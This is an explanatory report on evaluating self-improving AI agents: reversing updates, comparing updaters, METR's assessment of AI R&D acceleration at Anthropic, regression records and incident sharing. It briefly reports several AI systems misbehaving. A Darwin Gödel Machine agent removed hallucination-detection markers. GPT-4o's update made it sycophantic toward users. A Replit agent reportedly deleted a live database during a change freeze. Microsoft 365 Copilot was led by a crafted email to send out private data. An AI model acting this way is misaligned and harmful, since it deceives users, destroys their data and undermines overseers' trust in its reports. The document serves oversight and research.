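An update can be hard to reverse because an edit can destroy the information needed to undo it. Suppose an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new settings contain only the 60, so the agent can restore the 30 only if it saved that value. If the setting didn't exist before, undoing the change means deleting the setting. The order of changes can also matter, for example when an update inserts a new step at the front of a chain of programs.

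*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) tested whether models can write reliable instructions for undoing their own changes. The model gpt-oss-120b had one attempt at each of 600 tasks that required changes to an agent harness. It produced 478 useful changes, but 197 of them (41%) failed the recovery checks. A change passed only if its undo procedure worked from at least 19 of 20 starting states similar to those used in development and at least 19 of 20 with a different structure.

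The model rescued none of the 197 cases when asked to correct its undo procedures. The main obstacle was the limited set of recovery commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and routing but not files, network connections or the order of programs. When given commands for those too, the model rescued 180 of the 197. The original commands would have been enough in 48 cases, and the model rescued 38 of these once the feedback showed exactly which parts of the system it had failed to restore.

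Recovery on this scale would greatly reduce the compounding risk. Suppose each update has a 1% risk of serious loss and the team notices every loss immediately. If no update can be reversed, the chance of a lasting loss in 100 updates is 63%. It falls to about 34% if 41% of updates are irreversible, and to about 3.5% if only 3.6% are, as in *EvoUndo* after the repairs. This calculation is optimistic because real losses often take longer to notice and the reversible changes in the experiment were useful ones.

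The repairs were also less successful in a second test, which used 300 new tasks with 100 hidden starting states each. The rescue rate was 50% when the model had to pass only a few development states, but some of the procedures that passed failed on the hidden states. A stricter development test eliminated the observed false passes but reduced the rescue rate to 35%.

A plain copy of the affected parts, taken before the change, often works better than a written undo procedure. Sah and colleagues compared the two methods for undoing one change while keeping others:

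| What the other changes affected | Saved copy | EvoUndo |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of the harness | 300 of 300 | 243 of 300 |
| The same parts | 159 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo never succeeded where the saved copy failed. Teams should therefore save copies where they can, and use written procedures for what they can't copy. Both methods did much worse when other changes had affected the same parts, which is another reason to catch a bad update early. Restoring an entire earlier version avoids these conflicts but discards every good update made since.

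### Effects outside the system

Restoring a saved version of a system doesn't undo what the system has already done elsewhere. If an updated agent pays the wrong supplier, loading the previous version doesn't return the money. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent can also repeat a payment, because its restored memory contains no record of the first one. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request and rejecting duplicates, but an agent may word its second request differently, so the identifier no longer matches.

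One of their cases shows that the change outside the agent can be small. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. Instead of finding him in the staff chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge, from the logs of the 95 failed runs, whether restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been in only 35 runs. In 56, it attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are approximate because they depend on the model's judgement, but they suggest that saved versions alone would often not be enough.

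Outside effects need separate remedies, such as a refund or a correction to everyone who received a false message. Some, such as a data leak, can't be fully remedied. It is safer to delay irreversible actions until an update has proved reliable, or to require a person's approval for them. Pu and colleagues recommend recording the restored internal state separately from the outside effects that remain, so that a successful restore isn't mistaken for a full recovery.

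A recovery test should also continue after the restore. The updater that produced the bad change may produce it again, and later versions may have copied it into other memories or skills. In their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a weakness, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the harmful change could take effect again. They found little evidence on whether repairs last once a system resumes updating itself. A team can test this by restoring the system, letting it run for another 20 updates, say, and repeating the test that exposed the original failure.

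## Whether a system gets better at improving

The most ambitious claim about a self-improving system is that its current updater produces better updates than its old updater would have from the same starting version.

The size of successive gains doesn't show whether a system is getting better at improving. Suppose an updater raises a coding agent's success rate from 40% to 50% in ten updates. The updater then rewrites itself, and much later another ten updates raise the rate from 80% to 83%. The second gain is smaller, but the tasks the agent still fails at 80% are probably the hardest, and the original updater might not have been able to improve the agent any further at that point.

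### Comparing two updaters

A fair test starts both updaters from the same place. Pu and colleagues call this a paired continuation. A full version has six steps:

1. Save one version of the system, with its memory and tools, and make two copies.
2. Let the old updater improve one copy and the new updater improve the other. Neither updater may change during the test, or the result will also depend on how well it improves itself.
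3. Give both updaters the same language model, development tasks, evaluator and budget.
4. Have each updater choose its final version before anyone opens the held-out tasks.
5. Test both final versions on the same held-out tasks.
6. Repeat the comparison several times, preferably from several starting versions.

If G(U, v, b) is the gain on held-out tasks when updater U spends budget b on version v, then the new updater's advantage is

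G(U_new, v, b) − G(U_old, v, b).

Suppose five runs of the old updater gain 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, and five runs of the new one gain 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The new updater's average advantage is 2 points, with a standard error of 1. Two equally good updaters would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Repeating whole runs is expensive, which may help explain why so few of the studies in Chen and colleagues' review made this comparison with a matched budget.

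Another design, which needs fewer resources, compares single updates. The system in *Sivia* (2026) uses people's judgements of its work to learn to draw, and it revises its updater using a history of earlier edits, including rejected and harmful ones. The old and new updaters then revise the same skill in response to the same findings, and *Sivia* compares the two revised skills on 48 families of test tasks. This isolates the updater well, but it would undervalue an updater whose edits help only later, as some did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *FreeEvolve* (2026) tests whole searches on four benchmarks, and each method selects its final version before the held-out tasks are revealed. It also tests the learned updater with other environments and models, to check whether it has learned only tricks for one benchmark.

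The starting version can affect the gains far more than the updater does. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), several models took turns updating the harnesses of the same three agents. The table shows the gains in percentage points for five of the updaters. The last column covers tasks that use external tools through MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software.

| Updater | Opus 4.6 agent, coding | Sonnet 4.6 agent, coding | Qwen3-235B agent, coding | Average, coding | Average, external tools |
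|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 18.7 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 19.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 19.1 | 7.8 | 2.3 |

When Opus and Qwen3-235B updated the same agent, their results never differed by more than 2 points. If each had updated only itself, Opus would have gained 2.2 points on coding and Qwen 19.3, so Qwen would have looked much better at making improvements. Qwen would have gained so much more because it started at 20.7%, compared with 74.2% for Opus.

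The table also suggests that a better solver isn't necessarily a better updater. Before any updates, Opus solved over three times as many coding tasks as Qwen, but it was no better at updating a coding harness. It had an advantage on tasks with external tools. Differences of less than a point may well be noise, so the coding results are better evidence of rough equality than of any ranking.

### The Hyperagents test

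Hyperagents comes close to the full test. It is the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its agents can edit their own updater. Zhang and colleagues let the system evolve for 100 iterations on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They then took one evolved agent from each of five runs and gave it an unfamiliar task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The agent's updater stayed fixed while it produced up to 50 new versions of the grader. Their measure, improvement@50, is the gain in test accuracy from the starting grader to the best new one, which they chose using separate validation tasks.

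To find out which part of the evolved agent mattered, they also transferred the updater and the task-solving part separately:

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task-solving part only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Updater only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both parts | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

The comparison between "neither" and "updater only" is paired, since both start from the same grader and differ only in the updater. It is good evidence that the evolved updater was better at this job. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the full transfer, but an exact two-sided test with five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0625. They may have used a one-sided test or an approximation, and the difference is large enough that the choice of test hardly matters.

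It is less clear how much the updater improved. The starting grader scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the 62-point gain came from fixing the format. The original updater usually failed to fix even the format in 50 steps. The test therefore shows that the evolved updater could get a broken agent working, but it is weaker evidence that the updater could improve one that already worked.

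The evolved updaters had developed ways to track their own work. One had written a program that logged every version's score and calculated whether the scores were rising. The updaters also kept a lasting record of what had gone wrong. One note recorded that accuracy on paper review had dropped from 61% to 52% because the previous edit had made the agent accept 94% of papers. The next edit gave the agent explicit grounds for rejection. Such notes are useful for almost any task, which probably explains why the updater still worked in a new field.

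Human customisation did not transfer in the same way. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions by hand for paper review and robotics. Its median scores on those tasks were lower than those of Hyperagents, but not significantly. On mathematics grading, agents from these customised runs did not improve in 50 steps.

In a longer experiment, both systems could keep editing their updaters for 200 iterations. The one that began with a transferred agent reached 64% on mathematics grading and the one that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The learned updater seems to have provided a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

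### The cost of finding a better updater

Pu and colleagues ask separately whether the new updater does more with the same budget and whether the improvement justifies the resources spent finding it. An updater can do more with the same budget and still not improve enough to justify those resources.

Suppose the old updater needs $1,000 to achieve a certain gain and the new one needs $600. If finding the new updater cost $10,000, it pays for itself only after

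10,000 / (1,000 − 600) = 25 uses.

The old updater is the better choice for someone improving one agent, but the search is worth paying for at a company with hundreds.

Counting the earlier search also changes the longer Hyperagents comparison. The system that reached 64% had used 300 iterations, including 100 before it was given any mathematics, while the system that reached 61% had used 200. But the first 100 iterations also produced a working paper reviewer and a designer of robot rewards, so it would be unfair to count all of them toward the mathematics grader. Iteration counts also measure computation only roughly, because an updater that reads logs and memories may use more per iteration.

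Agent Plasticity, the study of game-playing agents, includes the cost of rejected edits when it measures gain per dollar, so an updater can't look efficient just because its failures weren't counted. Used alone, though, the ratio favours small, cheap gains. An updater that gains 2 points for $10 has five times the gain per dollar of one that gains 20 points for $500, but it may never gain more than those 2 points. Comparing updaters at several budgets would show whether it can.

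### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so the same question applies to a whole company. The updater is then the researchers, their AI tools and their computers. Nobody can copy Anthropic as it was in October 2025 and run one copy with the old models and another with the new ones, so an assessor has to compare the company with its past and rule out other explanations for any change.

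METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, attempted this between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal benchmark scores, records of computing power and staffing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025.

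The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

The statistical interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because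 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

#### A jump or a faster rate

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year, and one year an unusually good model adds another 8. The index rises by 20 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, even if the rate of progress is the same before and after the jump.

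In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's progress did not return to normal after jumping with Claude Mythos, because unreleased models kept the index rising at the faster rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that it did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. They also account for most of the difference between METR's estimate and the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

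The unreleased models are therefore important evidence, but outsiders can't test them. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but the public then has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

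#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR did not think these could explain how long it had lasted (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes were more important in late 2025.

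This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old one. AI therefore multiplies Anthropic's pace by about

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

The distinction matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

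On the calculation above, AI alone would not yet have doubled the pace. If AI's share is 80%, AI would account for a doubling only if the total pace were about 2.7 times the old one, a figure close to the top of METR's interval. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She may have been counting the total pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

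METR also lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

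### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the company.

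METR had already raised similar doubts in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026). That month METR also published its own survey, with separate questions about speed and value (METR, 2026). If an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken a person 20, the work is 20 times faster, but the chart's value may be close to zero if the researcher would never have bothered to make it by hand.

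Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. Suppose that staff work takes up 55% of the time needed for a research project, and the rest goes on training runs that nobody can shorten. If staff become 12 times as fast, the project takes

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of its former time, so the pace doubles. Even if staff work took no time at all, the pace would rise only to about 2.2 times the old one.

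Anthropic's own conversion is more pessimistic. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, quotes its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff reported a gain in productivity of about four times. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would require a gain roughly an order of magnitude larger, or about 40 times. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a gain of 12 times would then speed up progress by

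12^(ln 2 / ln 40) ≈ 1.6.

That matches the estimate of AI's contribution derived from METR's figures. Both calculations rest on rough judgements, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it shows that 12 and 1.9 don't have to conflict.

The amount of code is another imperfect guide. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed this figure using several standard economic models. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

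### Automation and pace

Anthropic's September 2026 index measures how much of its AI research and development involves its models. It found that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam points out that the index recorded AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but never completing it autonomously.

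The share of work that Claude leads doesn't directly show how much faster development becomes. The pace may hardly change if Claude leads the easiest quarter of the tasks and these never delayed a new model, but the effect could be much larger than the share suggests if Claude removes the main bottleneck. The index also doesn't count the benefit when Claude speeds up work that a person leads. METR's interviews suggest that this kind of assistance still accounts for most of the speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

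OpenAI's records give a less impressive picture of what models can do unaided. Naam found that they succeeded without human intervention on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, both in July and over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. In METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on coding tasks that take people three hours.

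These figures measure different things, as Naam acknowledges. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, while a real research task may depend on facts that nobody has written down. OpenAI's figure may also miss some progress. If researchers give better models harder work of the same nominal length, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of how long an AI can do research unsupervised.

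### Whether the acceleration will continue

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam accepts that AI is speeding up research but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple model shows what such a shortfall would mean. Suppose one unit of progress in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further r units, which in turn bring r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

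1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

A loop that needs to be five times stronger to reach r = 1 has r = 0.2, so the feedback adds 25% to the original progress. If it needs to be ten times stronger, the feedback adds about 11%. At r = 1 or above, total progress grows without limit.

Naam's case for a weak loop rests largely on diminishing returns. Researchers at OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per person as the company's average for 2025, and engineers shipped about seven times as much code, but experiments per researcher rose by a factor of only 1.6. This is good evidence that research output doesn't increase in proportion to AI use. But the comparison isn't controlled, and an experiment designed with a better model may be worth more than an earlier one.

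METR's evidence weighs against Naam's view but doesn't refute it. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The pace could also have doubled because Anthropic greatly increased its use of AI, in which case doubling the pace again might take another very large increase.

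The public benchmark trend can't settle the dispute, because it compares only two periods. It shows faster progress after October 2025 than before, which it would show whether the new rate is steady or still rising. If the loop is strengthening, next year's models should improve faster than this year's on the same tests, after allowing for any growth in computing power and staff.

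## What a record of a failed update should contain

A paper that reports only the best run of a self-improving system leaves out most of the system's failures. Readers never see the search branches that produced no improvement, the updates the loop rejected, the runs that used up their budget, or the earlier abilities that nobody retested.

Suppose a team starts 20 runs of a self-improvement method. Five run out of money before the final test. Of the other 15, nine end with a higher score than the starting agent, but three of those nine have lost an ability that users need. The method's apparent success rate depends on what the team reports:

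| What the team reports | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| The best run | 1/1 = 100% |
| All finished runs | 9/15 = 60% |
| All runs it started | 9/20 = 45% |
| All runs, after retesting earlier abilities | 6/20 = 30% |

The last two rows count unfinished runs as failures, which is useful to readers who want to know what the same budget would achieve. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more money, so the team should also list them separately. Leaving out rejected updates can also mislead readers. If each run tried 40 updates and kept four, listing only those four makes the updater look reliable, although nine in ten of its proposals failed the acceptance test.

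Complete logs can change how readers interpret a result. The Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs include its unsuccessful edits, and *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) used them to test whether an edit tends to fix the failure that prompted it. Of 145 edits with usable data, 12 fixed that failure, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. A typical SWE-bench edit in the main run fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six, though some of those changes are noise because each agent was tested only once.

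Rong He then simulated a search in which the average edit had no effect. Selection alone raised the best simulated agent to a median score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it shows only that selection could explain the rise. The system did better when agents edited themselves, but this advantage may have come from more usable candidates rather than better ones. In the SWE-bench logs, 49% of self-editing attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every edit.

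*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes the three patches that led to its best agent on Polyglot, one of which added an instruction to read the tests before writing code. This history helps explain how the agent works, but to judge whether such patches usually help, a reader would also need to know how often similar ones failed in other branches.

### The fields of a regression record

The table below is a complete record of a failed update to an invented coding agent. Its updater shortened command output to save money, and the agent could no longer repair some failed builds.

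| Field | Reason for including it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Others need the same starting point to repeat the comparison | v41, with its memory, language model version and server software |
| Exact change | A summary may omit the part that did the harm | v42 cuts command output after 2,000 characters; the changed lines are attached |
| Reason for accepting it | Shows which check let the update through | v42 solved 33 of 50 acceptance tasks and v41 solved 29; cost fell by 18%; one reviewer worried about lost details |
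| Evaluator version | A stricter test can look like a regression | Test suite 7, in use since v30; no judging model |
| Tests before and after | A reader can weigh gains against losses | 100 tasks, five attempts each: 343 successes for v41, 354 for v42 |
| Repeated-run variation | Helps to rule out chance | C++ build tasks solved per run, out of ten: 8 to 10 for v41, 3 to 5 for v42 |
| What was lost | Users can tell whether it affects them | Repairing C++ builds: 46 of 50 attempts before, 21 of 50 after. Java and Rust: not evaluated |
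| How it came to light | Reveals which test was missing | A user complained about v46; tests of v41 to v46 traced the loss to v42 |
| Cause and confidence | Others can check their own systems for the same fault | The compiler prints the decisive error late. High confidence: v42 with full output restored solves 45 of 50 |
| Repair | Shows what worked and what else had to change | v47 keeps the first and last 1,000 characters, and drops an instruction from v44 that relied on short output: 45 of 50 |
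| Retest after later updates | A later edit can bring the fault back | v57: 46 of 50; v67: 44 of 50; next test at v77 |

The overall success rate rose from 68.6% to 70.8%, while the rate on C++ builds fell from 92% to 42%.

Documenting the exact change takes more space when an update alters the model's weights. Ren and colleagues warn that a regression absorbed into the weights is very hard to trace. For such an update, the record should identify the starting model, the training data and the training settings, because a reader could learn almost nothing from a list of changed weights.

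"Cause" can also mean several things. Pu and colleagues distinguish the first error, the point after which recovery was impossible, and a missed chance to recover. In the example, the first error was cutting the output. The agent might still have recovered by saving the full output to a file and searching it, so a team could fix either the tool or the agent's behavior. The record should state which kind of cause it describes.

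The retest matters because a repair is also an update. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* distinguishes keeping an update from showing that it helps with later decisions, and the same distinction applies to repairs. A fix that works in v47 may stop working if v60 rewrites the same tool.

### What researchers already record

Existing practices cover many of these fields, but none of the four below covers them all.

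| Practice | What it provides | What a regression record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs | Each agent's parent, the proposed change and the result on each task | Repeated tests, cause, repair and retest |
| HGM-Dual's edit log | Each kept edit, with its effect on score, errors and behaviour | Evaluator version, tested cause, repair and retest |
| Ren and colleagues' reporting items | Results for a whole method | The update responsible for each loss |
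| Pu and colleagues' versioned records | Parents, proposals, decisions and the status of each requirement | The discovery, cause and repair of a particular loss |

HGM-Dual has the most detailed edit log of the four. Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *HGM-Dual*, developed it for agents that plan trips or choose products for a shopping cart. For each edit that it keeps, the system logs

(edit, functions added, removed or used, change in score, change in each type of error, change in behaviour).

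Before the next edit, the updater reads a summary of these entries for all the agent's ancestors. In the travel experiments, access to the log raised the share of edits that improved on their parent from 31.3% to 41.0% and lowered the share of previously tested cases that got worse from 37.6% to 31.9%. These differences are promising but uncertain. If the travel searches were about as large as the shopping ones, with 50 to 70 edits each, a 10-point difference would be slightly more than one standard error.

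The log still has a large gap. HGM-Dual usually creates three new versions at a time, adds the best to its archive and discards the other two, so later updaters can't learn from them. Paul and colleagues do count the tests of discarded versions toward the budget, which keeps the budget comparison fair. They suggest sharing results across the whole search as future work.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting a method's starting performance, its performance after a fixed budget, learning curves, results on held-out tasks, regression rates on previously solved tasks, and all resources used, including human help. If a model acts as judge, they also want its exact version, instructions and grading criteria. Reporting these items would have exposed most of the omissions in the example of 20 runs. But they describe the method as a whole, so a reader can't tell from a regression rate of 5% which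 update caused the losses or how to avoid them.

Pu and colleagues ask researchers to keep failed branches and include runs that exhaust their budgets. They also use the label "not evaluated", including for single requirements, which is useful because readers can easily mistake a blank for a pass. If a version has to meet eight requirements and the team has tested five, "no failures found" makes the version sound much safer than "five passed, three not evaluated" does.

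### Two post-mortems from AI companies

Public accounts of real failures are a way to test the format. The two best-known are from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. They can show which fields matter when a deployed system gets worse, but not how often self-improvement causes regressions, because neither system was changing itself.

#### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

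OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Marking sycophancy "not evaluated" would have made this gap obvious before the launch, although OpenAI might still have gone ahead.

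OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the first account, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller but tentative explanation. Several changes had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A record should therefore keep earlier explanations alongside revised ones.

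The account fills in five of the 11 fields well: the reason for accepting the update, what went wrong, how staff noticed, the suspected cause and the repair. It identifies the parent only as an earlier GPT-4o version and names some of the changes. It describes the test results without giving scores, and includes OpenAI's plans for sycophancy tests but no retest. It omits the evaluator versions and the normal variation between runs. An outsider can learn a good deal from it about OpenAI's decisions but can't check how large the regression was.

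The case also shows a weakness in the format, which is written as if each update contained one change. If ten changes each pass their own test, there are still 1,013 combinations of two or more to test. A team can't test them all, but it can test the final combination and then ten more versions, each with one change removed. For a model as large as GPT-4o, even that could be expensive, since each version may need its own training run.

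#### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

The quality of Claude's responses fell between early August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three intermittent bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems internally.

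The faults were in the infrastructure that ran the models, so a record of only the model's version would have made the system look unchanged. This is why the parent version in the example includes the server software. A frozen control would also have helped, because an unchanged model on the same servers would have got worse too.

At first the decline looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A hypothetical fault that affects 5% of requests and lowers their success rate from 80% to 40% would lower the overall rate only from 80% to 78%. By the earlier estimates, detecting that drop takes at least 1,500 tasks.

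Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that a useful record can start incomplete. On 12 September, staff added that one of the faults also affected another model, Opus 3. Ten minutes later they reported that they had found the causes and introduced a mitigation for each. They closed the incident on 17 September and linked to the full post-mortem.

A newer case involved changes to the products built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from 2026 to three separate changes affecting Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's API was unaffected, and the company had resolved all three issues by 20 April. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that one of the changes lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it respond faster. If so, the record should also include how much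 quality Anthropic had been willing to give up for speed, so that readers can tell an intended trade-off from a regression.

### The cost of keeping records

Testing every update in detail would often cost more than the search itself. Paul and colleagues estimate that 1,000 test runs of an optimised shopping agent cost between $300 and $910. At that rate, running 60 tasks five times each, or 300 runs, would cost about $90 to $270 per version. Testing 100 updates this way would take 30,000 runs and cost about $9,000 to $27,000, while the longest searches in their main experiments used 4,000 runs.

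A short entry for every proposal is much cheaper than a full record, because the loop already has the parent, the change, the evaluator version, the score and the decision. The team can write the full record only when a version it has kept or deployed loses something important. It could also retest ten randomly chosen rejected updates, for roughly $900 to $2,700, to check whether its acceptance rule discards good ones.

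Logs can expose private data, such as users' code or messages. Pu and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare full, redacted and selectively kept records of the same runs. Researchers would measure how well people could trace failures with each version and how much sensitive information they could recover from it.

### An agent's account of its own failures

The agent should not write the whole record, even though it can read its own logs quickly, because its explanation may be wrong. In a further experiment, Rong He added faulty rules to the instructions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and asked it to diagnose its mistakes and revise the instructions. One rule was to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" when the test required "5".

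Seven of the model's 12 diagnoses of such failures mentioned the rule, but six of those seven incorrectly stated that the model had not followed it. None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly. The model did better with a rule about rounding, which it correctly linked to five of six failures. An AI assistant classified these diagnoses without a second coder, and larger models may do better, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. Still, a regression record that lists the wrong cause could lead later updates to strengthen the fault.

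More capable agents may also control the evidence as well as the explanation. Pu and colleagues note that research agents can run the experiments, score the results and write the report, which leaves reviewers to judge the agent's own account. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent removed the markers used to detect hallucinations, which shows that an agent can tamper with the evidence without any human attacker.

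It is safest to have a program that the updater can't alter fill in the versions, changes and scores. The agent can suggest a cause, but the record should label it unconfirmed until someone has tested it, for example by undoing only the suspected change and checking whether the lost ability returns.

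## How records of regressions could be shared

Teams can learn about a harmful update from another team's regression record, but only if they can find the record. Public databases of AI failures exist, and a few laws require companies to report serious ones. These channels mostly collect reports of harm and security flaws, whereas most regressions in self-improving systems probably haven't harmed anyone.

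### Harm, near misses, flaws and losses

The invented coding agent whose updater shortened its command output could give rise to four kinds of report:

| Kind of event | Example | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | The agent ships a faulty build and a customer loses data | Incident databases and, for serious harm, regulators |
| Near miss | A reviewer stops the faulty build minutes before its release | Some incident databases |
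| Reproducible flaw | Anyone who sends the agent a very long error message can make it reveal a password | Flaw disclosure programmes |
| Loss without harm | The agent repairs 21 of 50 C++ builds, down from 46 | Usually nobody |

A regression causes harm only if the worse version reaches users, they need what it has lost, and nobody corrects the result in time. Suppose a self-improvement loop causes 100 regressions, of which 20 reach users and two cause harm. A database that recorded every case of harm would still miss the other 98 regressions.

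Real databases show a similar gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which counts as harm. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. This counts as a demonstrated flaw because no source documented harm to a customer.

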